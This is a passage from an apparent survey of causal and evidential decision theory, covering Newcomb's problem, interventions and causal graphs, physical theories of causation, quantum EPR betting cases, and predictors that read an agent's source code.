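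Suppose an experimenter assigns the acts by coin toss, but the predictor knows in advance how the coin will land. The agents assigned one box all receive $1,000,000, and those assigned two receive $1,000. The coin has influenced both the act and the contents of the box, so the difference of $999,000 does not measure the effect of the act. If the agent is a program, a sound experiment would let the predictor copy the code and decide whether to fill the box, and only then toss the coin and override the program's output. The box would then be full equally often in both groups.

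### Is an ordinary choice an intervention?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's own code or brain produces its act, and the predictor has studied that code or brain. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that the whole dispute between CDT and EDT comes from whether an agent conditions on performing an act or on an intervention that brings the act about. If deciding is an intervention, EDT's own formula recommends taking both boxes, because the intervention is uncorrelated with the prediction. Glymour and Meek conclude that the two camps share a rule of rational choice and disagree about what happens causally when someone decides.

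In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock extends this proposal to agents who have crystal balls or can travel in time. He treats causal models as a way to make explicit what someone assumes about causes and which question they are asking. Pearl goes further and considers it common sense that an agent should regard every genuine choice as an intervention.

Stern thinks Pearl is wrong, and his argument depends on why the predictor errs. If the predictor cannot be wrong, nothing can change the act independently of the disposition, since any such cause would sometimes make the agent act against its disposition. The agent therefore cannot intervene, and Stern thinks it should take one box. He says the same about a predictor with a 95% success rate whose errors are irreducibly random, where one-boxing has an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. He also considers a predictor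 that is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. These errors have a cause, but it isn't the agent's deliberation, so the agent still has no reason to think it can make itself an exception.

The graph above can be changed to match this last case by having agents always act on their disposition and the predictor misread it 1% of the time. Acts and predictions are still observed to match 99% of the time, and the do-operator still gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. CDT's advice is therefore the same wherever the errors come from, but on Stern's view the agent in the changed case should take one box.

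An agent may not know whether it is intervening. Glymour and Meek's framework extends naturally to this case by averaging the two theories, weighting CDT's figure by the agent's credence that its decision is an intervention and EDT's by the remainder. With a 95% accurate predictor, this average favours taking both boxes only if that credence exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, shows that this extension fails. Suppose Moriah also suspects that an obsession with Halloween might explain her decision, and that the same obsession gets people ostracized at school. Her decision could then be evidence that she will be ostracized, but it is still no evidence that she lacks iron. The averaged theory nevertheless counts both correlations once she doubts that she is intervening.

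Stern's solution is to add the intention to act as its own node and condition on it. Moriah spreads her credence over graphs that connect the intention to her obsession and graphs that don't, and she leaves out any graph that connects it to her iron levels. The resulting theory handles a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent wants them dead as long as it isn't one of them, and it believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, it should press if it starts out confident enough that it isn't a psychopath, but under Stern's theory it should refrain, which is also what most philosophers think. The drawback is that, in the smoking case, the correlation with cancer becomes relevant again for anyone who suspects that the common cause has influenced their intention. Stern accepts this, although he acknowledges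 that almost everyone else thinks the agent should smoke.

Some philosophers reply that an agent who cannot intervene has no decision to make. Stern answers with Michael Dummett's argument that someone facing a perfect predictor still doesn't know whether they will take one box or two, and believes they will do whichever they decide. They still have to choose, and the thought that the predictor already knows doesn't help them do so.

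If Glymour and Meek are right about what separates the two theories, a program whose code the predictor has read can't easily follow CDT. Suppose the program ignores random input. Its decision and the predictor's forecast then both follow from its code. Only a malfunction could change the act independently of the code, and the decision is not a malfunction. So a program that treated its decision as exogenous would have a false belief about itself. Schwarz raises a more general doubt. In an experiment, the payment or instruction that makes people act is an event separate from the act. An ordinary choice may not include such an event, and without one the agent has only the act to condition on.

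A causal decision theorist can avoid these problems by treating do(A = a) as a test of what the act influences, without claiming that the agent's decision is exogenous. A heating engineer can find out whether a boiler depends on the thermostat's switch by flipping the switch by hand, and the finding still holds when the room's temperature flips it in normal use. Overriding a program's output would likewise show that the money in its hand depends on the output and that the contents of the box do not, and this remains true when the code produces the output as usual. The test establishes physical dependence between events, but it does not show that an agent should ignore the evidence its act provides or resolve the complaint that CDT evaluates acts the agent's code makes impossible.

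### Which node is the act?

So far the graph has come with a node labelled "act". In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call CDT underspecified because it does not explain how to draw such a graph. An accurate physical description of a computer contains transistors, and one of a person contains neurons, but neither has a basic item called the act. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a modeller can often draw a boundary around part of the description and call it the agent's action, but they doubt that this is always easy or that it always preserves what the agent needs to know.

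An agent's boundary can be hard to find when the agent runs on several machines. Suppose three servers each compute an answer, and a robot arm carries out any answer that at least two of them output. If all three output "one box", changing any single server's output doesn't affect the arm's movement, but changing all three does. The modeller has to know that the servers make up one agent before the do-operator can give a useful result. Soares and Fallenstein also mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, so a boundary drawn around the board would have left out part of what made the circuit work.

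Their other case is an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computing than others. For example, a quick answer might be worth 8 and a thorough answer 10, but the thorough answer takes a long computation, which heats the machine and does damage worth −5.

| Where the modeller puts the act | Quick answer | Thorough answer | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output, with probability h of overheating | 8 − 5h | 10 − 5h | Thorough |
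| The start of the computation | 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Quick |

If the node is the output, the heat comes from an earlier stage, so cutting the arrow into the output makes the machine seem equally hot either way. An agent using this graph would choose the thorough answer and get 5 when it could have had 8. Soares and Fallenstein think graphs can probably represent such problems, but say it isn't obvious how.

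Moving the node to an earlier stage fixes the problem with heat, but it can also change whether a prediction counts as an effect of the act. Suppose a sensor reads the processor halfway through the computation and fills the opaque box accordingly. CDT recommends taking one box if the act is the start of the computation, because the box's contents are then downstream of the act, but two if the act is the final output, even though the physical events are the same. Both positions give the same answer when the predictor copied the stored code and finished its work before the agent started computing.

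### An agent that its environment computes

Everitt and colleagues offer a formal physicalistic model, in which the environment contains the agent and computes its actions. Much of AI research instead uses a dualistic model, in which the agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. The dualistic model suits a program that plays chess. In the physicalistic model, the environment also has a hidden state, which includes facts about the agent that the agent cannot observe. At each time step, the hidden state and the history influence the action, and all three influence what the agent perceives next.

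An action in this model is both a means to an end and evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign of bad air in the room. Their toxoplasmosis problem has the structure of the smoking lesion, with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats in place of the lesion. Petting a kitten is pleasant and is evidence of having the parasite, but it does not cause the infection.

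The model also covers long sequences of actions. EDT can extend to them in two ways, because the agent may treat either its next action alone or its whole future policy as evidence. CDT can extend in only one way, because an action that the modeller sets from outside is not evidence about anything earlier. Setting the future actions as well would therefore not change what the agent should expect to see next. A CDT agent does, however, learn from its past actions. If it remembers petting every kitten it met last year, it should raise its credence that it has the parasite.

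This shows that the do-operator does not require an agent outside physics. The calculation still works when the environment produces the action in the ordinary course of events. However, the agent's model must give every available action a nonzero probability, even if the agent's actual policy is deterministic, because EDT cannot condition on an action with zero probability. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch between the model and reality. They do not address Soares and Fallenstein's problem, because their graph already has a node for each action and they assume that the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter.

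### Finding decisions by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to work out from experiments which variables are decisions. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of the cheese, and going left gives it 30%. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left.

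To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which specifies how that variable responds to its parents. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and the others are the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether another mechanism changes in response. Two further tests identify the goals and the decisions:

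- A variable is a goal if the agent still adapts to changes in its mechanism after the experimenter has cut off the variable's own effects. Getting the cheese passes this test. The mouse's position fails, because the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is once its position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese.
- A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to a goal but stops adapting when the experimenter cuts off the variable's effects. If the mouse's choice no longer moved it anywhere, it would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was.

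Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct graph under five assumptions. The assumptions require, among other things, that every agent chooses optimally in every situation the experimenter creates, and that the experimenter can change each mechanism at will, in a way the agents can respond to. Real programs and people satisfy these conditions only roughly.

The method makes some progress with Soares and Fallenstein's cases. The algorithm assigns decisions to one agent if they adapt for the sake of the same goal, so it could group the three servers together. It could also reveal that an overheating machine chooses how long to compute, if the machine switched to shorter computations when heat became more damaging. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter must start with a list of variables and a way to measure and set each one. Someone who left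 the length of the computation off the list would not discover that it was a decision, and the method does not show how to derive a suitable list from billions of transistors.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching in the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally is not, because it no longer adapts. Suppose a company trains a program, freezes it, and lets a predictor read the result. The choice of program during training is the variable that adapted to consequences, and the prediction causally depends on it. A causal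 decision theorist who took this variable as the act would recommend training a program that takes one box. If the act is instead the movement of the robot's hand at noon, the prediction is still causally independent of it.

### The same problem for EDT

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that EDT, like CDT, requires specifying which part of the world model is the agent, even though EDT never cuts any arrows. He was writing about naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs about it. EDT needs this specification because it conditions on a statement of the form "the agent takes action a". Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that anyone formalizing EDT must be able to express that statement for every available action. If the world model describes only particles, someone still has to specify which arrangements of particles make the statement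 true.

The objection therefore gives no general reason to prefer EDT, but misplacing the act is often worse for CDT. In the overheating case, an EDT agent can take the output as its act and still get the right answer. Choosing the thorough answer is evidence of a long computation and so of heat, so EDT values it at 5 and the quick answer at 8. EDT gives the same advice for any node that carries the same information about the payoffs. CDT also needs to know which events come before the act and which come after.

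## What physics adds: signals, time order and transferred quantities

To apply CDT, an agent has to know which events its act could affect. Relativity gives part of the answer. It implies that no influence travels faster than light, so an act can affect only events in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from the act could reach at or below the speed of light. If a robot's hand closes on a box at noon, the movement can't affect anything on the Moon until about 1.3 seconds later.

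### Light cones and backward causation

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, points out that CDT needs a consistent account of which events an act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, these events lie in the past. Under relativity, they also include every event that a light signal sent at the time and place of the act could not reach in time.

This condition rules out some events, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining ones depend on the act. Everything on Earth one second after noon is inside the future light cone of the robot's movement, but almost none of it depends on the movement. Suppose the predictor writes down its forecast in the morning but fills the box at one minute past twelve, working only from its notes. The filling is then in the act's future light cone but still doesn't depend on the act. Other sciences can rule out further candidates.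 Cavalcanti notes that relativity doesn't prohibit a choice from changing our genes, and that we dismiss the idea because of what we know about genetics.

The speed limit alone doesn't exclude the past either. An influence could in principle travel backwards in time without ever exceeding the speed of light. To rule this out, we have to add that causes come before their effects, and Newcomb's problem is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the agent gives credence r to the hypothesis that its choice reaches back and determines what is in the opaque box. It gives the remaining credence to the two usual hypotheses, on which the contents are the same whatever it does. Taking one box is $999,000 better on the first hypothesis and $1,000 worse on the others, so its expected advantage is

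r × $999,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive if r is above 0.001, so a CDT agent that assigned backward causation a probability above one in a thousand would take one box. An agent might have to consider backward causation if its predictor used a crystal ball. It has no reason to do so if the predictor copied a file and analysed it, because ordinary processes running forwards in time explain the predictor's success.

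### Marks and conserved quantities

Some things seem to move faster than light. If a powerful lamp turns once a second, its spot of light crosses a wall 50,000 km away at more than 300,000 km per second. This breaks no law, because the lamp produces the spot at each place separately, so the spot at one place doesn't produce the spot at the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes how such cases led philosophers to distinguish causal processes, such as a moving billiard ball, from pseudo-processes, such as moving spots and shadows.

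In 1984, Wesley Salmon proposed that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. A process transmits a mark from A to B if a single local interaction at A changes one of its characteristics, and the change is present at B and at every stage in between without further interactions. A moving ball is a causal process by this test, because a scratch made on it stays there. A white spot of light moving across a wall is not, because a red filter held against the wall turns the spot red only while it passes the filter.

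Salmon has a problem whether he keeps or drops the last condition. If he drops it, the spot counts as a causal process, because someone could run along the wall holding the filter in front of it. Keeping it excludes sound waves, which exist only through continual interactions in the air. The term "characteristic" is also too vague. Early in the morning, the leading edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. Later it is closer to the Opera House, and the shadow then keeps this new characteristic as if it were a mark.

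Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that Salmon's theory collapses into a counterfactual theory of causation. Salmon's definition does refer to how a process would have continued without the interaction. If Froeyman is right, a test based on marks can't be independent of the counterfactual one.

Phil Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, gives two definitions:

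- A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

A world-line is an object's path through space and time. A thrown rock carries momentum from the thrower's hand to a window and passes some of it to the glass, so the throw caused the window to break. A shadow has a shape and a speed, but no energy or momentum. Salmon later adopted a similar theory, but he required a causal process to transmit a conserved quantity, not just possess one.

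### Connection without difference, and difference without connection

Suppose a player puts a chalk mark on the white ball and then strikes it into the black ball, which drops into a pocket. Causal processes and interactions link the chalking to the black ball's fall, but the ball would have fallen without the chalk. James Woodward uses this example to show that Dowe's definitions don't identify which features of a process matter to the outcome. In 2000, Dowe published further conditions that handle a related case, in which someone electrically charges a rolling steel ball before it hits another ball. No interaction links the first ball's charge to its momentum, so the charging doesn't count as a cause of the collision. It is harder to apply these conditions to the chalk example.

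Every choice involves physical connections of this kind. When an agent reaches for the transparent box, the agent's hand reflects light onto the opaque one and warms it very slightly, which connects the act to the opaque box and whatever is in it. The temperature of any banknotes inside depends on the act, but their number does not, and the agent cares only about the number.

Firing a gun raises the opposite problem. In an example from Jonathan Schaffer, a catch holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch out of the way, and the spring then drives the striker into the cartridge. The energy that sets off the cartridge comes from the spring, not the finger, so Dowe's theory doesn't count pulling the trigger as a cause of the shot.

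Dowe calls cases like this quasi-causation, along with preventions and omissions. He accepts that they are very common. Even holding someone's head under water is quasi-causation, because it kills by keeping oxygen out. On his account, an act A prevents an event B if A happens, B does not, and some process meets two conditions:

1. A interacts with the process.
2. If A had not happened, the process would have caused B.

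The second condition is a counterfactual, so conserved quantities alone no longer settle the matter. Dowe accepts that quasi-causes can be means to an end and can raise the chance of an outcome, and he thinks the distinction between quasi-causation and causation is important only in metaphysics. Schaffer replies that if quasi-causation plays the same role as causation in explanation, decision and inference, it has the better claim to be called causation. CDT doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved, because an agent that wants the gun to fire should pull the trigger whether pulling it causes the shot or only quasi-causes it.

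CDT therefore needs difference-making, for which a physical connection is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Connection is still a useful check, since anyone who claims that an act changed a box's contents should be able to identify a process that ran from the act to the box, or one that the act blocked or released.

The check is also limited because connection has no direction. In Dowe's theory, two events are connected if either causes the other or a third event causes both. When a predictor reads the agent's code, one process runs from the code to the prediction and another from the code to the act, so the act and the prediction are connected. We can't tell from the theory of conserved quantities that neither causes the other. Salmon and Dowe take the direction of causation from an asymmetry that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described. Events often correlate because they share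 a past cause, but hardly ever merely because they share a future effect.

### A quantum version of Newcomb's problem

Quantum mechanics raises a doubt about the light-cone condition. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results even when light would not have time to travel between the measurements. Local hidden variable theories try to explain the correlations by properties that the particles carried from their source. Cavalcanti shows that these theories have the same mathematical form as CDT.

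Suppose Alice chooses a measurement A and gets the result a, while Charlie, far away, chooses B and gets b. If neither can affect the other's result, CDT's probabilities are

P(a, b | A, B) = Σ P(K) × P(a | A, K) × P(b | B, K)

where K is again a dependency hypothesis. A local hidden variable theory uses the same formula, with the particles' hidden state in place of K. It rests on two assumptions, each of which has a counterpart in CDT:

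- Statistical independence: the hidden state is equally probable whatever Alice and Charlie choose to measure. In CDT, the agent weights K by P(K) and not by P(K | A).
- Local causality: given the hidden state, neither result depends on the distant measurement or its result. In CDT, K screens off the act from everything outside its influence.

In 1964, John Bell proved that no theory of this form can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have since borne out the quantum predictions. Cavalcanti turns this result into a game. Alice is in Amsterdam and Charlie is in Brisbane, each with a long row of numbered boxes. Every box has a red button and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. Alice and Charlie press their buttons simultaneously. For each pair of boxes with the same number, the host multiplies the numbers on the two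 marbles. He then averages these products for each combination of colours, with Alice's colour first, and calculates

F = ⟨red, red⟩ + ⟨red, green⟩ + ⟨green, red⟩ − ⟨green, green⟩

If Alice plays, she wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take $1,000.

Suppose each box already contains one marble of each colour. Write a_r and a_g for the numbers on Alice's marbles, and b_r and b_g for those on Charlie's. The four products for one pair of boxes then combine to

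a_r × (b_r + b_g) + a_g × (b_r − b_g)

If Charlie's two numbers match, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, these values are reversed. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, and F can't be expected to exceed 2 as long as the choice of buttons is uncorrelated with the numbers. Entangled particles can produce an F of 2√2 (about 2.828), so almost all players win.

The host tells Alice that the boxes predicted which buttons she and Charlie would press, and that the numbers were printed to match those predictions. Pressing a button destroys the other marble, and opening a box destroys both, so nobody can discover a prediction and then defy it. If Alice follows CDT and believes the host, she treats the numbers as independent of her choice. She calculates that F will be at most 2 and takes the $1,000.

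A CDT agent who knows that the boxes contain entangled particles has to decide what explains the correlations. Cavalcanti considers four possibilities:

| Explanation | Claim | Highest F in CDT's calculation, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | No causal link lies behind the correlations | 2 |
| Nonlocal causation | A measurement influences the distant particle | 2.828 |
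| Superdeterminism | The particles' hidden states are correlated with the choices of measurement | 2 |
| Backward causation | The choice of measurement affects the particles' earlier states | 2.828 |

He argues that a rational agent should give at least a little credence to the first or third explanation. If this credence is ε, CDT's expected value for F is at most

2ε + 2√2 × (1 − ε)

This is below 2.828 for any ε above zero. Cavalcanti concludes that the host can always set a winning threshold above CDT's expected value and below the quantum prediction.

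Moving the threshold isn't enough, however, when the prize is all or nothing. If ε is 0.05, the formula gives 2.787, below 2.8, but that figure is an average over explanations, and the same explanation holds for every box. In CDT's calculation, F has a 95% chance of being about 2.83 and a 5% chance of being at most 2. Playing is therefore worth about $950,000, and Alice should play. To make her decline, the host could raise the sure payment to $960,000. She would then refuse a game that, according to quantum mechanics, she is almost certain to win. Raising the sure payment can repair the argument for any ε above zero, but if ε is small, she gives up only a small part of the prize.

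Watching other people win wouldn't change Alice's mind, because all four explanations predict the same results. Cavalcanti concludes that either CDT is wrong or it makes an agent's bets depend on differences between interpretations of quantum mechanics that no experiment can detect.

### Ahmed and Caulton's bets, and two replies

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, go further and conclude that CDT should be rejected. They consider eight hypotheses about the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) experiment on entangled particles. For three of these, they construct bets where CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics, and they argue that any nonzero credence in one of the three is a strong reason to reject CDT. They concede that the conflict doesn't arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation.

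Ahmed gives a version of the argument in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz sets out and criticizes that version in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*. Two devices each have three settings and answer "yes" or "no". They always agree when their settings match, and they agree 25% of the time when their settings differ. The agent chooses two different settings and then bets on whether the answers will agree. A winning bet on "same" pays $2, and a winning bet on "different" pays $1. Given the observed frequencies, the expected payoff is 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 for "same" and 0.75 × $1 = $0.75 for "different".

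Ahmed argues that CDT nevertheless endorses a bet on "same". The reasoning goes like this:

1. Neither device influences the other, so the chance of each answer on one device is independent of the other device's setting and answer.
2. Independent devices can be certain to agree on matching settings only if every setting has one answer that both devices are certain to give.
3. There are three settings and only two possible answers, so at least two settings share an answer.
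4. The agent doesn't know which settings these are, but for at least one pair its credence in agreement must be 1/3 or more. Betting on "same" for the likeliest pair is then worth at least $0.67, and no bet on "different" is worth more.

Schwarz objects that the first step contains exactly the assumptions that Bell refuted. Ahmed answers that the chances in CDT should measure causal influence, and so need not match long-run frequencies. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance works like this. Suppose someone has already run the experiment with matching settings and now offers a bet that the answers agree. Buying the bet doesn't influence the answers. If that made the chance of agreement 1/2, it would be 1/2 even though the devices already display the same answer.

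In a second reply, *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper argue that CDT needs physical dependencies, not causation in any deeper metaphysical sense. Quantum mechanics describes lawlike dependencies between distant results, whether or not we call them causal, and a CDT agent should use the chances it predicts. They also point out that two of Ahmed and Caulton's three hypotheses deny the independence that the argument also assumes. Anyone who accepted the assumptions, including a follower of EDT, would bet against the evidence. They think much the same reply works against Cavalcanti.

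This reply can't count every reliable correlation as a dependence, or CDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues mention a difference that could mark the boundary. Conditioning on common causes removes the correlation in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's code accounts for both the act and the prediction, but it doesn't remove the quantum correlations. The reply is therefore convincing if the quantum correlations are acausal. It is less convincing under superdeterminism, where earlier conditions would explain the correlation between the hidden states and the choices of measurement. A CDT agent that believed in superdeterminism would have the same reason to decline Cavalcanti's game as to take both boxes. But Cavalcanti acknowledges that few people find superdeterminism credible, because it requires what looks like a conspiracy between particles and experimenters.

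### Does causal dependence reflect the agent's point of view?

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starts from the role that causal beliefs play in decisions rather than from the physical facts that establish dependence. He considers it part of the nature of causation that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences it uses to decide. On his view, if a deliberating agent should treat an act as evidence for an outcome, it should also believe that the outcome causally depends on the act.

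Price models this on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain rational credence. He allowed an exception for someone with a crystal ball, who may reasonably trust the ball over the known chances. Ned Hall suggested that no exception is needed, because the chances themselves are strange in such cases. Price treats causation the same way. He thinks causal and evidential dependence coincide in Newcomb's problem, but that the causation is strange, since the predictor filled the box earlier and the dependence would have to run backwards in time.

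On this view, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box in what Price calls the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, and both agree with traditional CDT in more realistic versions. He expects critics to object that this merely changes the meaning of "causation", and that changing what a word means can't make an irrational act rational.

Price's proposal would make CDT's test partly circular. A two-boxer argues that the agent should ignore what the act indicates about the money because the money doesn't depend on the act. If Price is right, the agent can't establish that the money doesn't depend on the act without already knowing which evidence to take into account when deliberating. Experiments and known mechanisms still guide most causal beliefs, and an agent can learn that a thermostat controls a boiler without using a decision theory. But the test is circular in the cases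 where CDT and EDT disagree, which are the cases it was supposed to decide.

A defender of mind-independent causation can begin with Salmon's objection to Bertrand Russell, who had defined causal processes by the inferences they allow. Salmon objected that most causal processes in the history of the universe had nothing to do with human knowers. Rocks transferred momentum to other rocks long before anyone deliberated. In Newcomb's problem, a process likewise runs from the agent's code to the prediction and on to the money, and none runs from the agent's hand back to the money. Conserved quantities don't supply the direction of these processes, but Reichenbach's asymmetry would also hold if there were no agents.

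This answer gives CDT something physical to test for, and so avoids the circle, but it doesn't explain why an agent should care more about these physical facts than about the evidence its act provides. Price says his own view has the advantage of making the practical importance of causation easy to understand. Someone who holds that causation is independent of minds has to defend its importance separately, as Lewis does in his objection to EDT.

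## How a predictor that has read the source code is connected to the act

Suppose a programmer finishes an agent's code at eight in the morning. At nine the predictor receives a copy. By ten it has worked out which act the code will produce, by analysing the copy without running it, and has filled the opaque box or left it empty. The original code stays in a robot until noon, when the robot runs it and takes one box or two.

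These events form a fork, with the code as the common cause. One branch leads from the code through the copy and the analysis to the contents of the opaque box. The other leads from the code through the robot's processor to the movement of its hand. The branches meet again only when the agent collects its winnings. The prediction therefore doesn't depend causally on the act, whether one tests this by supposing Lewis's small miracle, by setting the act's value in a causal model, or by looking for a physical process from the hand back to the predictor.

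The prediction and the act still almost always match, because both reliably follow the code's output. Suppose the predictor works out that output correctly 99.1% of the time, the robot carries out its code correctly 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then correct in 0.991 × 0.999 = 99.0% of cases. The act is therefore still evidence about the prediction for an agent that doesn't yet know what its code will output.

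### Changing the act, or changing the code

The prediction depends on the code but not on the act, so the effect of a change depends on where in the fork someone makes it. Let q now stand for the predictor's accuracy and p for the credence that the opaque box is full, and suppose the robot always carries out its code.

| What someone changes | What changes as a result | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
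|---|---|---|---|
| The act, at noon | The winnings | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| The robot's code at 11:00, after the copying | The act and the winnings | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| The code at 8:30, before the copying | The copy, the prediction, the opaque box, the act and the winnings | q × $1,000,000 | (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

At 11:00, CDT gives the same advice about rewriting the robot's program as about moving a hand, though rewriting seems the more fundamental change. An engineer can install any code she likes then, but the predictor used the version it received at nine. Two-boxing code earns $1,000 more whatever p is.

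At 8:30 the engineer's choice affects both branches. One-boxing code is then worth more than two-boxing code by

(2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive if q is above 0.5005. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing code is worth $990,000 and two-boxing code $11,000. EDT assigned these values to the acts at noon. CDT assigns them to the code at 8:30 because the code is a cause of the prediction, so choosing the code changes the probability of each prediction by as much as learning of the choice would.

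Soares and Fallenstein make this distinction for an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They agree with CDT that someone who can reprogram just one of the two after the copying should make it defect. But they think anyone writing the agent's code before the copying should not make it follow CDT.

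*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* turns the early change into a new problem, "Newcomb v2.0", in which the player submits a program and a person reads it before filling the boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that the player should submit a program that takes one box. In a longer version, the program faces a series of box pairs, some filled by the code reader and some at random, and receives an input before each choice. If the input reveals how the boxes were filled, the best program takes one box when the reader filled them and both when they were filled at random. If the input reveals nothing and the reader is 99% accurate, a program that always takes one box does better than one that always takes two, as long as the reader fills more than about one pair in 980.

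### Applying CDT to the decision rule

Causal graphs can represent the choice of code by including a variable for the decision rule, the mapping from observations to acts that the program carries out. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the rule replaces the disposition in the earlier graph of Newcomb's problem. One arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another runs from the rule to the way the predictor makes its forecast. The paper then compares two calculations:

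- CDT applied to acts: E[U | do(act = a), observations]
- CDT applied to rules: E[U | do(rule = r)]

The agent's rule causes both the act and the prediction. Setting the act directly cuts its link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas setting the rule changes both. An agent who applies CDT to rules therefore takes one box. This use of CDT still relies on ordinary physical causation, and an experimenter could in principle measure the probabilities it needs by randomly assigning agents rules instead of acts.

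The second formula also leaves out the agent's observations, and the paper calls the resulting theory "updateless" for this reason. The omission makes no difference in the usual Newcomb problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses. It matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million there. Once an agent takes into account that it can see the money, no choice of rule can make the money more or less likely to be there. CDT applied to acts takes both boxes, and so does EDT. Agents of either kind usually find the million missing, and their expected winnings are

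0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that chooses its rule before taking any observation into account can plan to take one box if the million is there and both boxes if it isn't. It expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

The predictor in this case has to forecast a response to a particular observation. If it tried to forecast the act itself and then showed the agent the result, the agent could follow the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing" and make every forecast false. In a graph, the act and the prediction would depend on each other, forming a loop. The paper avoids the loop by letting the prediction depend on the agent's rule. This suits a predictor that reads source code, because the code records how the agent would respond to each observation.

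However, a single variable for the rule treats the code at 8:30 and the code at 11:00 as the same thing. If a modeller gives each its own node, the prediction depends causally on only the earlier one. So CDT applied to rules recommends one box if "rule" means the code before the copying, and both boxes if it means the code in the robot afterwards. An engineer could choose the earlier code at 8:30, but nobody can choose it at noon. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the calculation as a guide to which rule to install and still reject it as advice to the agent at noon, whose choice cannot affect the prediction.

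### Enforcing a decision theory on a population

Sjölander's 2026 paper also treats the way an agent decides as a cause of the prediction, but its variable is the decision theory the agent follows. Sjölander uses a structural-equation model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random error term. The agent's winnings are

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

Here x is the small prize and z is the large one. A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects it to take both and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from A to Y, since the prediction comes before the act. But an arrow runs from the agent's decision theory to Y, because the predictor may observe things that the theory affects, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. The predictor may also use background facts such as age, sex and education, which can influence the theory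 but are not effects of it.

Sjölander then considers a policy-maker who could make everyone follow one theory, perhaps through education or regulation. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing is higher if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Suppose too that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. A population that follows CDT collects the small prize every time but finds the large one less often, so its average winnings exceed those of a population that follows EDT by

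x − zΔ

CDT does better only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. If a predictor reads the code and is right about both kinds of agent with probability q, Δ is 2q − 1. The threshold for q is therefore 0.5005, the same as for the choice of code at 8:30. At 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and the EDT population averages $979,000 more than the CDT population.

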